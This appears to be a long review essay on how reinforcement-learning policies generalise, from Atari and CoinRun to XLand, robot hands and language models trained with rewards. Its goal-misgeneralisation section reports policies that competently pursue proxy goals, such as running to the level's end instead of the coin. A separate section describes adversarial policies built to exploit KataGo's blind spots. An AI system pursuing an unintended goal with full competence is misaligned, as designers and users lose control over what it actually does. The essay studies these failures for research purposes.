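- The final data cover 128 people, or eight or nine per game. In the easier Frostbite, the 95% confidence interval for their average score runs from 1,369 to 15,306.

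People also bring knowledge from outside the game. Someone who has crossed a road knows that a parked car is harmless, and may recognise a boxer in any colour. The policies learned only from the game, though they played far more of it than the people did, about 39 days of continuous play (200 million frames). This difference in experience matters for explaining why people adapt better, but not for finding out whether a policy will still work after the game changes.

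The study's main measure also makes the policies look worse. It is the percentage change in score after subtracting a random policy's score from each result. By this measure, people lost 37% in Ms. Pac-Man and PPO lost 98%, but the policies started from much higher scores. In the new maze, people scored 674, DQN 602 and IMPALA 631, while a variant of DQN scored 1,412. In Pong, DQN and PPO lost to the lazy opponent by about 15 points, and people lost by about 12. After the change, several policies were roughly as good as a person with half an hour's practice.

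The drops are still real, and measuring them doesn't require human players. PPO went from winning nearly every exchange in Boxing to winning about half. A policy trained on each changed game would be a better reference than human scores because it would show how many points were available there, but Blüml and colleagues trained only on the original games. Their results support the claim that high scores in one version of a game are poor evidence of competence in another. The title's claim about human intelligence goes further, although a footnote restricts "intelligence" to adapting to simplifications of this kind.

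### Competent behaviour with the wrong aim

In most of these experiments, the policies played less skillfully. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) studied a different failure, in which a policy keeps its skills but uses them for something that doesn't earn the reward.

"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" (Langosco et al., 2022) describes a PPO policy trained on 100,000 levels of CoinRun, more than enough to prevent memorisation according to measurements by Cobbe and colleagues. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall. When the policy was tested on new levels with the coin placed at random, it still jumped over pits and avoided monsters, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. The policy had learned to deal with new obstacles because the obstacles varied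 across the training levels, but the position of the coin had not varied.

When the coin was placed randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the policy went for it much more reliably in the test, and a higher proportion helped further. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) replicated the experiment and found that scattering the coins over the rightmost fifth of each training level was enough to produce a policy that could collect coins anywhere in a level.

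Even a policy that ignores coins will sometimes run into one. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often by making the coin invisible, and found that their policy missed the coin slightly less often when it was visible. The policy might therefore have had a weak tendency to collect coins. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, suggests that such an advantage could instead arise because a trained policy has learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck. The paper also presents an algorithm that keeps learning in the test levels, without any information about reward, and comes to pursue the coin. This isn't zero-shot transfer, since the policy changes after it meets the new conditions.

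Langosco and colleagues then tested whether the CoinRun policy was heading for the end wall or simply going right. They made the wall permeable, and in all 114 cases where the policy reached it, the policy continued through to the other side. Its critic gave the highest values to positions just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no noticeable difference to its estimates. The two parts of the actor-critic program had therefore learned different proxies for the coin.

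They found similar behaviour in other games:

- A policy trained in mazes with cheese in the upper right corner went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere.
- A policy trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89% of the time.
- In a game that rewards opening chests, a policy trained where keys were scarce went out of its way to collect every key when keys were plentiful, although it needed only half of them. It sometimes even tried to reach the pictures of keys that the game displays to show what the player is carrying.

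### Telling the two failures apart

A policy that gets stuck in a pit and one that runs past the coin both earn nothing, so the generalisation gap, which measures only lost return, doesn't distinguish them. Langosco and colleagues argue that their consequences can differ greatly, because an incompetent system can cause accidents, but one that competently pursues the wrong thing can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad states.

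They make the distinction precise by comparing two explanations of a path through a grid. Under the first, the policy is heading for a particular square and occasionally makes a random move. Under the second, it follows a fixed table that gives a move for each type of square it might be facing, such as an empty square or a wall. They calculate the path's probability under each explanation, averaging over all possible destinations for the first and all possible tables for the second. A policy shows goal misgeneralisation if it earns little reward and its paths are more probable under the first explanation.

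This method gave a probability of 0.9999 that the behaviour was goal-directed for a path leading to the goal's former location, and 0.07 for a path that wandered at random unless it happened to cross a memorised route. The method thus separates clear examples of the two failures, but the researchers generated these paths with simple rules rather than taking them from trained networks. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so they judged the CoinRun policy by watching what it did.

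The method also depends on which goals it allows. As in inverse reinforcement learning, any behaviour is optimal under some reward. Langosco and colleagues avoid this problem by considering only rewards for reaching a particular square. In Abel and colleagues' terms, they have chosen a standard for what counts as a goal, which is reasonable for a maze.

"Goal-directed" here means only that a destination predicts the behaviour well. A policy could go right and jump over obstacles without representing the end of the level or planning a route to it. Langosco and colleagues state that their experiments don't demonstrate an internal search for ways to reach a goal, the kind of search Taufeeque and colleagues looked for in Sokoban networks. Although the frozen policy is goal-directed in this limited sense, it doesn't meet Kenton and colleagues' definition of an agent, which requires it to adapt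 when the effects of its actions change. It still goes right when going right no longer leads to the coin.

### Did training ever settle the goal?

One can object that the CoinRun policy made no mistake. In every training level, "reach the coin" and "reach the end" required the same actions and earned the same return. The designers meant the first, but nothing in training favoured it over the second. A person who had played only those levels, without instructions, might also run for the end, although most people would probably guess that coins are worth having. On this view, the fault lies in the ambiguous training set rather than the policy, so "misgeneralisation" is the wrong term.

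Langosco and colleagues accept much of this. They describe the task as underspecified and write that failure is unavoidable if the learning algorithm's built-in preferences don't happen to match what the designers intended. But they argue that the reward function was correct. It rewarded only collecting coins, so a designer who checked it would have found no error. The ambiguity came from the levels, and a designer may not notice that two features always occur together until one appears without the other.

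The objection is also less convincing where training did provide some evidence. In another version of the maze experiment, the researchers placed the cheese at random within a region around the upper right corner. Going to the exact corner was no longer a perfect strategy, so the training reward favoured looking for the cheese. Yet the policy kept relying on the location until the region was quite large. In the chest game, keys were never a perfect substitute for chests either, since only chests earned a reward. The researchers suggest that the policy may have learned to collect keys because it succeeded at this more often than at opening chests, and because collecting keys was correlated with reward in training.

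These cases seem to conflict with the finding that varying 2% of levels had such a large effect in CoinRun, but the kind of variation may explain the difference. In the varied CoinRun levels, the coin could be anywhere, so running to the end often failed completely. In the mazes, the cheese was still near the corner, so a policy that went to the corner would often end up close to it.

A policy could also have handled the ambiguity without resolving it. If it is unclear whether the coin or the end of the level earns the reward, the best plan is usually to collect the coin on the way and then continue to the end, which takes a few extra steps but succeeds either way. Ghosh and colleagues' theory supports this kind of behaviour when training leaves several environments possible. Ordinary training gives a policy no reason to learn it, because the coin was always at the end of the level.

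### Go programs and unusual opponents

A policy can meet unfamiliar conditions even if the rules, board and goal stay the same. KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human, learned mainly by playing against itself. Like AlphaZero, it combines a network with a search through possible moves. Formally, KataGo's opponent is part of its environment, so a new opponent is a new environment.

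In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained policies specifically to defeat KataGo. These policies won more than 97% of their games against it, even when it was running at superhuman strength. They won by leading KataGo into situations where it made serious blunders, not by playing Go well.

The attack wasn't limited to a single network, since it also worked against other superhuman Go programs without any further training. Human experts could learn the method and use it to beat such programs consistently without a computer's help, so the weakness doesn't depend on a precise sequence of moves that only a machine could find.

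This differs from testing a policy on randomly chosen new levels, because the researchers trained the opponent to find the program's weaknesses. A program that loses 97% of games to such an opponent can still beat almost everyone else. Its results against ordinary players are good evidence of how it will do in further games against them, but they don't rule out positions it handles badly. Sutton and Barto raised the same possibility about TD-Gammon, the backgammon program.

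KataGo's failure looks like lost competence rather than a different goal, since there is no sign that it had any goal other than winning. Searching ahead did not protect it, because the search relies on the network to judge the positions it reaches. If the network misjudges a whole class of positions, the search can lead it towards them.

Wang and colleagues found that versions of KataGo trained against such opponents still had the underlying weakness, because they had not learned to recognise the general mistake behind the known attacks. In CoinRun, training on a small number of varied levels was enough to redirect a policy towards the coin, but there the researchers knew which feature to vary.

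## Policies trained across many environments

When researchers don't know which features of an environment will change, they can vary many of them during training, so that shortcuts that work in one environment fail in others. This only removes shortcuts that fail in some of the training environments. Training on 100,000 different levels of CoinRun, for example, did not help when the coin was in the same place in every level.

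Variety also creates a difficulty, because environments that look alike may call for different actions. The can-collecting robot could do nearly as well as possible in two offices by searching once and then waiting if it found too few cans. A person wrote that rule, but training can produce something similar if the office changes between episodes. After a search, a recurrent network's memory can depend on how many cans the robot found. Weights that use this memory to choose between searching and waiting produce more reward across both offices than weights that ignore it, so the updates favour them. Researchers call this meta-learning, because slow changes to the weights produce a faster form of learning in the network's memory.

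### A robot hand trained in simulation

In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) at OpenAI trained a policy with memory in varied environments to control a five-fingered robot hand. Ordinary software worked out which faces of the cube to turn, and the policy moved the fingers to either turn the top face by 90 degrees or flip the cube to bring another face to the top. They trained it entirely in simulation because collecting enough experience on a real hand would have been difficult and expensive.

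A simulator never matches a real hand exactly. Domain randomisation addresses this by changing friction, gravity, delays and other properties between episodes, in the hope that the policy will also cope with the real values. Someone normally has to choose the ranges by hand. Akkaya and colleagues automated the choice:

1. Training starts in a single simulated environment based on measurements of the real hand.
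2. The algorithm picks one property, such as the size of the cube, and sets it to the edge of its current range. It draws the other properties at random.
3. If the policy does well enough on average at that edge, the algorithm widens the range there. If the policy does badly, the algorithm narrows it.
4. The process repeats with other properties for as long as training lasts.

By the end, the simulated cube's width varied from 4.9 to 6.6 centimetres and gravity from 6 to 14 metres per second squared. (On Earth it is about 9.8.)

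They first tested the method on an easier task, turning a block to a series of target positions, with a maximum of 50 in a row. They trained two policies for about two weeks with the same network and settings. The policy with manually chosen ranges averaged 42.5 successes in simulation and 2.7 on the real hand. The policy with automatic ranges averaged 40.5 in simulation and 13.3 on the real hand. The simulated test used the manually chosen ranges, so the first policy was scored under its own training conditions, and its high score poorly predicted its performance on the real hand.

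The table gives results for the Rubik's Cube on the real hand. Each successful turn or flip counts as one step, and the full scramble takes 43 steps. The researchers had the hand scramble a solved cube, which is as hard as solving a scrambled one.

| Ranges and training time | Source of face angles | Average steps | Half the scramble | Full scramble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by hand, two weeks | sensors in the cube | 1.8 | 0% | 0% |
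| Automatic, two weeks | sensors in the cube | 3.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic, several months | sensors in the cube | 26.8 | 60% | 20% |
| Automatic, several months | cameras | 12.8 | 20% | 0% |

Each row covers only ten trials, so the 20% represents two successes. The scramble was also unusually hard, since it takes 26 quarter turns to solve, the most that any cube requires. After months of training that included about 13,000 years of simulated experience, the policy still didn't complete the scramble when it relied on cameras alone.

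### What the hand's memory did

Akkaya and colleagues ran 10,000 simulated trials of 50 cube flips each to test whether the policy learned about its surroundings while its weights were fixed. The first flip took about 1.6 seconds longer than later ones, which settled at around 4 seconds. Part of this improvement came not from memory but from the hand gradually moving the cube from its random starting position into a more convenient one.

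Erasing the policy's memory mid-trial separates the two causes because it leaves the cube where it is. After each erasure, the next flip took longer, then later flips sped up again, so the policy had been using information stored in its memory.

In another test, the researchers jammed a random joint partway through. The policy failed more often at first, then gradually recovered, but never did quite as well as when the joint was jammed from the start. The researchers suggest that the policy may have kept relying on what it had learned about a working hand, or may have had less time to learn about the broken one.

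The researchers also trained small classifiers to predict properties of the simulated world from the policy's memory. At the start of a trial, the classifiers did little better than guessing. Within ten seconds, they predicted with over 80% accuracy whether the cube was larger or smaller than average. Accuracy for the mass of the Rubik's Cube was only 50% to 60%, perhaps because mass matters less for turning its faces.

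This is in-context adaptation within a single task. The policy could adjust to an unfamiliar cube or a stiff joint, but the only goals it had ever received were turns and flips. It still completed several turns and flips when the researchers put a rubber glove on the hand or tied some fingers together, though they did not measure how much these changes reduced its performance.

### Generating tasks in XLand

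*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan et al., 2021) varied the task as well as the surroundings. Its simulated world, XLand, contains ramps, platforms, coloured objects and up to three players. Software generates the landscape and gives each player a goal made of simple relations joined by "and" and "or". In hide and seek, for example, one player's goal is to see the opponent and the other's is not to be seen.

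The policy receives its goal and a first-person view as inputs. It gets a reward of 1 for each step on which the goal is met, for up to 900 steps, or two minutes. The reward is not an input, so the policy has to infer from the view whether the goal is met.

Most randomly generated tasks are too easy or too hard to teach a policy much. Before using a task, the software runs it ten times with the current policy and ten times with random actions. It accepts the task if the policy rarely gets a high score but reliably does better than random actions, and if random actions don't score well. Several policies train in parallel with different thresholds for these tests, and copies of the better policies replace the weaker ones. Without this selection of tasks, the score at the 10th percentile of tasks, a measure of how the policy does on its weaker tasks, fell by about 65%.

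Training ran for five generations, and each one after the first began by imitating the best policy from the generation before. The final policy earned some reward in 95% of the test tasks. Stooke and colleagues examined the rest and found that people couldn't do them either. Some required making an uncooperative opponent hold an object. The policy therefore earned some reward in every task that was possible, but a task counted even if the policy was rewarded on only one of 900 steps.

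They also report a median score of 112% relative to the best combination of policies they had already trained, not to the best possible score, which is unknown. The test tasks came from much the same generator as the training tasks, so these results mostly concern new tasks similar to those used in training.

### Following a goal, and falling into a chasm

A further 42 tasks, written by hand, included situations that the generator rarely or never produced. In one, the policy had to reach an object on a platform that had no ramp. It threw objects around until a slab landed against the platform, froze the slab in place with a gadget and walked up it. Stooke and colleagues allow that the throwing, though it looks like part of deliberate tool use, may only have been a habit of moving objects around when nothing else worked.

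The policy's response to a change of goal is better evidence that it pursued its goals. In 500 simple tasks, the researchers replaced the goal partway through an episode, which had never happened in training. The policy scored almost as well as when they also cleared its memory at the switch. This test is possible in XLand because the policy receives its goal as an input, whereas a CoinRun policy receives no goal and its tendency to run right is fixed in its weights. The test covered only goals with a single relation, and the other players stood still.

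Some of the handwritten tasks defeated the policy completely:

- When a chasm separated it from an object, it fell in and could not get out. It should have built a ramp across.
- It failed when it had to build several ramps to climb several floors.
- Another player was programmed to follow it, and its goal was to get that player onto a particular floor. It did not discover that it could lead the other player there.

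The training worlds had no inescapable pits, and Stooke and colleagues suggest that the policy acted as if it could not get trapped. Generating an enormous number of worlds did not correct this, because they all lacked such pits, much as every CoinRun level had its coin at the end.

More training repaired at least one of these failures. The policy learned to lead the other player after another 100 million steps, or about half an hour of training, on an easy version of the task that involves following. Across a selection of the handwritten tasks, the same kind of extra training raised its average score from 39% to 77% of the maximum, while a new network trained for the same half hour reached 9%. The earlier training gave the policy a useful start, though this isn't zero-shot transfer.

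### Learning hidden rules within minutes

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes AdA, a successor that DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team built to handle tasks that nobody could solve at the first attempt. The new version of XLand has rules about what happens when objects meet. For example, when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, a purple cube may replace them both. The software can hide some or all of a rule, so the policy has to experiment to find it.

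During training, AdA had up to six trials of 10 to 40 seconds at each task. The world reset after every trial, but AdA kept its memory. A failed first trial could therefore help if it revealed a rule that was useful in the second. Unlike the earlier XLand policy, AdA also received its latest reward as an input, which showed directly which experiments had worked.

The team again selected the training tasks. One of its methods kept an archive of tasks with high estimated regret, which is the difference between the best possible return and the return the policy gets. It measured regret only on the final trial, so a task would drop out if the policy did well on it after some practice, even if the task was confusing at first.

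In these tasks, networks whose memory let them look back at stored records of earlier steps learned to adapt. An ordinary recurrent network, which has to compress everything it has seen into a fixed set of numbers, did not. The best network was a transformer, the design used in most large language models.

The team compared AdA with people on unseen tasks it had written by hand, and reports that AdA adapted within minutes, as quickly and effectively as trained human players. The comparison counts only experience during the test. The first phase of AdA's training alone lasted four billion steps, or about 17 years of play at these tasks' rate of 7.5 steps per second. The people had a lifetime's experience with real objects, but far less practice with this kind of puzzle. The result is therefore good evidence that a frozen policy can adapt quickly to a new XLand task, but not that it needs as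 little experience as a person to acquire that ability.

XLand 2.0 has more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks, far too many for a network to store a separate solution to each, so AdA must have learned something that applies across tasks. But the rules all use the same simple language of conditions and objects, and AdA had to discover such rules throughout its training. Its success on new combinations of these rules doesn't show that it could discover a different type of rule.

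### One algorithm or one network

AdA and the XLand policy are each a single network that handles many tasks, but reports of a "general" system sometimes concern the training algorithm. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023; a version appeared in *Nature* in 2025) presents DreamerV3, an algorithm that did well on more than 150 tasks with the same settings. It was the first to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human examples or other prior training. As Murphy explains, Dreamer learns a model of its environment and trains its policy on imaginary sequences of events that the model generates.

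DreamerV3 trains separately on each task. The version that learned Minecraft did not learn the other 150 tasks. The paper's conclusion lists learning a single world model across domains as future work.

DeepMind's Gato is general in the sense that one network performs many different tasks. Reed, Żołna and colleagues trained it on 604 tasks in *A Generalist Agent* (2022). With the same weights, it can play Atari games, caption images, hold a conversation and stack blocks with a robot arm. Its context determines whether it produces words, button presses or joint movements. Success on its training tasks doesn't show that it could transfer to new ones.

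Gato's breadth also gives little evidence about learning by trial and error. *A Generalist Dynamics Model for Control* (2023) points out that Gato was trained for all its control tasks by behaviour cloning, which means it learned to copy recorded actions. That study instead used Gato's design to predict the effects of actions, and chose actions by planning with the predictions.

Training one network on many tasks by reinforcement learning can make it worse at each of them. *SEAgent* (2025) describes a system that learns to operate computer software. When its developers trained a single network on several programs at once, it did worse than networks that each specialised in one. They instead trained the specialists first, had a single network imitate the specialists' successful attempts, and continued reinforcement learning from there. The resulting network did better than the specialists.

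More recently, *SIMA 2* (Bolton, Lerchner and colleagues, 2025) presented what its developers call a generalist embodied agent for virtual worlds. "Generalist" could mean that the agent is skilled in many familiar worlds or that its skills transfer to new ones, and outside researchers would have to test the two separately.

### A theorem about success at many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, a policy that can achieve many different goals needs some knowledge of how its environment works. This knowledge is a world model, meaning an approximation of the environment's transition probabilities (the chances of reaching each next state after each action).

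The theorem applies to finite environments with at least two actions, where the transition probabilities never change and every state can be reached from every other. The policy is deterministic, observes the full state and receives a goal as input. A goal can be a sequence of n subgoals, where n is the goal's depth. A goal can also offer alternatives, such as repairing a machine or finding an engineer.

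The policy doesn't have to be perfect. For every goal up to depth n, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best chance that any policy could have. If δ is 0.5, for example, it succeeds at least half as often as the best possible policy. Anyone who can give such a policy goals and see which actions it chooses can then estimate each transition probability p with an error of at most

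√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The proof works by offering the policy a series of bets. Suppose an observer wants to find the probability that the can-collecting robot's battery stays high after a search, which is actually 0.8. The robot's policy now accepts goals, and the observer gives it the goal of searching ten times on a high battery, recharging in between when necessary, and satisfying *either* "the battery stays high at most r times" *or* "the battery stays high more than r times". The observer sets up the goal so that the robot's actions reveal which alternative it is pursuing.

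| r | Chance of at most r | Chance of more than r | Better alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 12% | 88% | more than r |
| 7 | 32% | 68% | more than r |
| 8 | 62% | 38% | at most r |
| 9 | 89% | 11% | at most r |

An optimal policy switches from "more than r" to "at most r" when r reaches 8, which it would do only if the probability were between about 0.74 and 0.84. The observer has therefore learned roughly how the battery behaves without looking inside the network or watching any searches. With 100 searches instead of ten, the range narrows to about 0.79 to 0.80. Repeating this for every state, action and outcome produces a complete model.

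An imperfect policy may switch a little too early or too late, which makes the estimate less precise. With p = 0.8 and δ = 0.5, the error is at most 0.25 if the policy can handle goals of depth 11, and at most 0.08 at depth 101. So even a policy that often fails must contain an accurate model if it maintains this success rate on long enough goals. Rare events are an exception, because if p is 0.001, the limit on the error at depth 101 is about 0.006, six times the probability. A policy could meet the standard while its model is still badly wrong about how often a rare accident happens.

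Richens and colleagues also tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their policies failed some goals completely at every depth, so the theorem's guarantee did not cover them. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a small average error, which shrank as the policies learned to handle longer goals. This suggests that good average performance may be enough for the method to work, at least in a small environment.

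### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem doesn't apply to policies that only pursue immediate results. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover any information about the transition probabilities from a policy that is optimal only for goals one step ahead. Choosing the best action for such a goal requires knowing which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work. If a robot with a low battery only has to be fully charged at the next step, it can always choose to recharge without knowing how often a search would drain the battery.

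The theorem also doesn't cover policies with one fixed goal, such as the CoinRun policy and the can-collecting robot's original two rules, because an observer can't offer them a choice of goals. Such policies might still contain a model. Taufeeque and colleagues examined the Sokoban network's weights and found what seems to be a partial model.

The theorem also doesn't show that a policy plans. A gigantic table listing the right action for every goal and history would meet the conditions, and an observer could work out the transition probabilities from it. But choosing an action would only require looking it up, without predicting anything. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they prove only that the policy encodes a model, not that it uses the model to plan, so the theorem alone doesn't show that the policy is an agent in Turner's sense.

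Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free path" to general agents, and that this removes a major reason for training systems without an explicit model. The first conclusion follows if "general" means meeting their standard of competence. The second is less convincing, because the theorem implies that a competent policy must acquire this knowledge somehow, but not that designers should build a separate model to hold it. Ordinary model-free training might be the easiest way to acquire it.

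It is also unclear which existing systems meet the standard. The XLand policy got no reward in the chasm task, so δ would be 1 for that goal and the theorem would guarantee nothing. XLand is also partially observable, and the original theorem covers only fully observable environments. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to partially observable environments and to policies that act at random, and requires less generality of the policy. A policy that randomises its actions therefore still has to learn about its environment.

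The theorem of Richens and colleagues concerns new goals in an unchanged environment. For new environments, they cite Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt's 2024 result that a policy that can adapt to enough changes must have learned which variables cause which. They conclude that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than reaching new goals. The can-collecting robot, for instance, might know that its battery tends to run low on searches that bring in many cans. That could be enough to reach any goal in its own office, even if it doesn't know whether carrying cans drains the battery or whether long searches use more power and also find more cans. In an office with heavier cans, it would need to know which explanation is right.

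## Language models trained with reinforcement learning

The XLand policies and the robot hand's policy started from random weights, so nearly everything they could do came from training in simulated worlds. But before a large language model receives any rewards, it goes through pretraining, in which it learns to predict an enormous amount of text. If it later does well in an unfamiliar environment, the ability may come from the text, the rewards or both.

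### Text as action and observation

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and ordinary software draws one and adds it to the text. This mapping from text to probabilities is a policy in the usual sense, and each token is an action. A designer can also count a whole message or a tool call as one action, much as the actions in Sutton and Barto's driving example can be defined as muscle movements or choices of destination.

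| Term | Solving a maths problem | Answering a question with a search tool |
|---|---|---|
| Action | the next token, or the whole solution | a search query or a final answer |
| Observation | the problem | the question, then the passages that each search returns |
| Reward | 1 if the final answer is correct, otherwise 0 | 1 if the final answer is correct, otherwise 0 |
| Episode | one solution | a limited number of searches and an answer |

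A guide on ICLR Blogposts applies Sutton and Barto's definitions of these terms to programs that operate a computer. In the guide, the operating system, browser and applications form the environment, and a screenshot is a partial observation of it.

The reward is easy to compute when a problem has a known answer or when code must pass a set of tests. For other tasks, developers can use a grader, such as a second model trained on people's preferences. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) uses a checking program that returns a comment as well as a reward. The model's next input contains everything the model and the checker have written so far, so the model can correct its answer.

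A common algorithm for this training is GRPO, a policy-gradient method that needs no critic. The model attempts the same problem several times, and GRPO scores each attempt by

advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two are correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update makes the tokens in the correct attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely, even where the steps were sensible. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

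### What the model brings to its training

A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts will succeed in fewer than 1% of such groups. Reinforcement learning therefore works much better if the model can already solve some of its training problems, and pretraining often provides that ability. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested a model with 7 billion weights before any reinforcement learning. It already completed 67% of tasks in BabyAI (a grid world), 34% in TextCraft (a game about crafting items) and 29% in WebShop (a simulated online shop).

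Training can stall when the starting model lacks the necessary skills. Chu and colleagues tried to apply reinforcement learning directly to a base model, one that had only been pretrained. It gave long, rambling responses from which the checker could not extract an answer, and every attempt failed. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) found that their model's success rate on SciWorld, a simulated laboratory, stayed near zero even after extensive reinforcement learning. They therefore trained it on expert demonstrations before applying reinforcement learning.

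In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), base models that solved more of the test problems within several attempts generally also did better after reinforcement learning. This fits the idea that reinforcement learning mostly builds on abilities a model already has, but it doesn't settle whether reinforcement learning can also create new ones.

### Learning from demonstrations or from rewards

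The usual alternative to reinforcement learning is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce example answers token by token. Chu and colleagues compared the two on a card game and a navigation task. In the card game, the model had to combine the numbers on four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the navigation task, the model learned to give compass directions such as "northeast" and was then tested on relative ones such as "slightly left". The prompt always stated the current rule.

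They started with a model that had already undergone some SFT, then trained it further with either SFT or reinforcement learning, using equal amounts of computation for each. The table shows the percentage of card games solved and of navigation steps chosen correctly under the new rules.

| Task | Starting model | More SFT | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards described in text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
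| Cards shown as images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation from text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation from images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

Reinforcement learning also did better than supervised fine-tuning (SFT) when only the images changed. Training on routes in New York with reinforcement learning raised the model's success rate in other cities from 16.7% to 77.8%, whereas SFT reduced it to 11.1%.

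Much of the contrast under the new rules is due to SFT's poor performance. In the card game, reinforcement learning added only about three points, and the model still failed 85% of the time. SFT may have done badly because the rule never varied during training. The model could do well in training without reading the rule, just as the CoinRun policy could do well without looking for the coin, which was always at the end of the level.

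*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) supports this explanation. SFT models trained on varied instructions could follow new variants. Adding worked reasoning to the examples also helped them with harder problems, such as larger Sokoban boards. With both changes, SFT matched or surpassed reinforcement learning on the study's tests. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) likewise points out that Chu and colleagues trained without long examples of reasoning.

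The amount of data also affects how well a model generalises. Reinforcement learning generates many attempts at each problem, while SFT often uses a single demonstration. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* that SFT generalised much better when it had as many correct attempts to learn from as reinforcement learning did. It generalised as well as reinforcement learning when the total number of attempts generated was the same, and better when the examples also came from a careful mixture of sources.

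The title "SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes" is therefore too broad. Chu and colleagues showed that training on a narrow set of demonstrations can make a model ignore its instructions, but they didn't show that all training on demonstrations does this. Reinforcement learning doesn't always correct the problem. When they applied it to a model that had already had too much SFT, the model kept using the old card rule.

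### Counting success over many attempts

A higher score after reinforcement learning could mean that a model solves new problems, or that it more reliably solves problems it could already solve sometimes. To separate these, researchers use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

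Suppose a test has two problems. Before reinforcement learning, a model solves the first in 30% of attempts and the second in 5%. Afterwards it solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second. The table gives its average pass@k over the two problems.

| Attempts allowed (k) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.5% | 45% |
| 4 | 47% | 50% |
| 8 | 64% | 50% |
| 64 | 98% | 50% |

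The trained model is much better with one attempt and much worse with 64. Which model looks more capable depends on k.

In practice, researchers don't know p. They record n attempts, count the c correct ones and calculate the chance that a random selection of k would include a success:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If one of four attempts is correct and k = 2, there are six possible pairs. Three of them contain no correct attempt, so the estimate is 1 − 3/6, or 50%.

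### Yue and colleagues' comparison

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found the same kind of crossing in real models. They tested models on maths, programming and problems with images, before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts, k, rose into the tens or hundreds. On one maths benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at k = 128. In another experiment, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while pass@256 fell.

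To check whether this result came from lucky guesses based on faulty reasoning, the researchers read the solutions to the hardest school-level maths problems that each model had answered correctly. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The curves also crossed in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests.

Yue and colleagues conclude that current reinforcement learning makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but doesn't give it new ways of reasoning. They also tested a small model trained on a stronger model's solutions, and its pass@k was higher than the base model's at every k tested. A network of that size can evidently learn to solve more problems, so size didn't limit the models trained with rewards.

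### Whether a rare solution counts as an ability

When a base model succeeds only occasionally in hundreds of attempts, its correct answers are useful mainly to someone who can check them automatically. Someone who needs a legal opinion or a travel plan usually can't do that, so for them a rise in pass@1 is a real gain in what the model can do.

Treating pass@k as a limit on ability is also problematic, because softmax gives every token a probability above zero. Unless the sampling settings exclude unlikely tokens, a model could eventually write any solution. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random typing would succeed with enough attempts, but reply that their base models succeed within a realistic number. However, a CoinRun network with random weights also has some chance of producing any sequence of moves in a level, and nobody would conclude from this that training such a network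 teaches it nothing.

Making familiar steps more reliable can also make a long solution possible in practice. If a problem takes ten steps and a model gets each one right with probability 0.1, it solves the whole problem about once in ten billion attempts. If training on shorter problems raises the probability to 0.9 per step, it solves the long problem about 35% of the time. The model could already do each step before this training, but no realistic number of attempts would have produced the complete solution.

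*The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) cites two studies in which models learned individual skills through supervised fine-tuning and then learned to combine them through reinforcement learning. The order of training may also matter. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims that training on a planned sequence of problems can take a model beyond the abilities of its base version.

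"RL Excursions during Pre-Training" found that applying reinforcement learning directly to a partly pretrained model raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on school maths problems. When SFT came first, reinforcement learning mostly made the model more consistent. But in some of Yue and colleagues' tests, the base model overtook the model trained with reinforcement learning only at larger values of k, so an advantage at 32 attempts might disappear with more attempts. They left open whether a model given much more training could overtake the base model. Raising the number of attempts per training problem from 8 to 32 helped slightly, but the base model still scored higher at large k.

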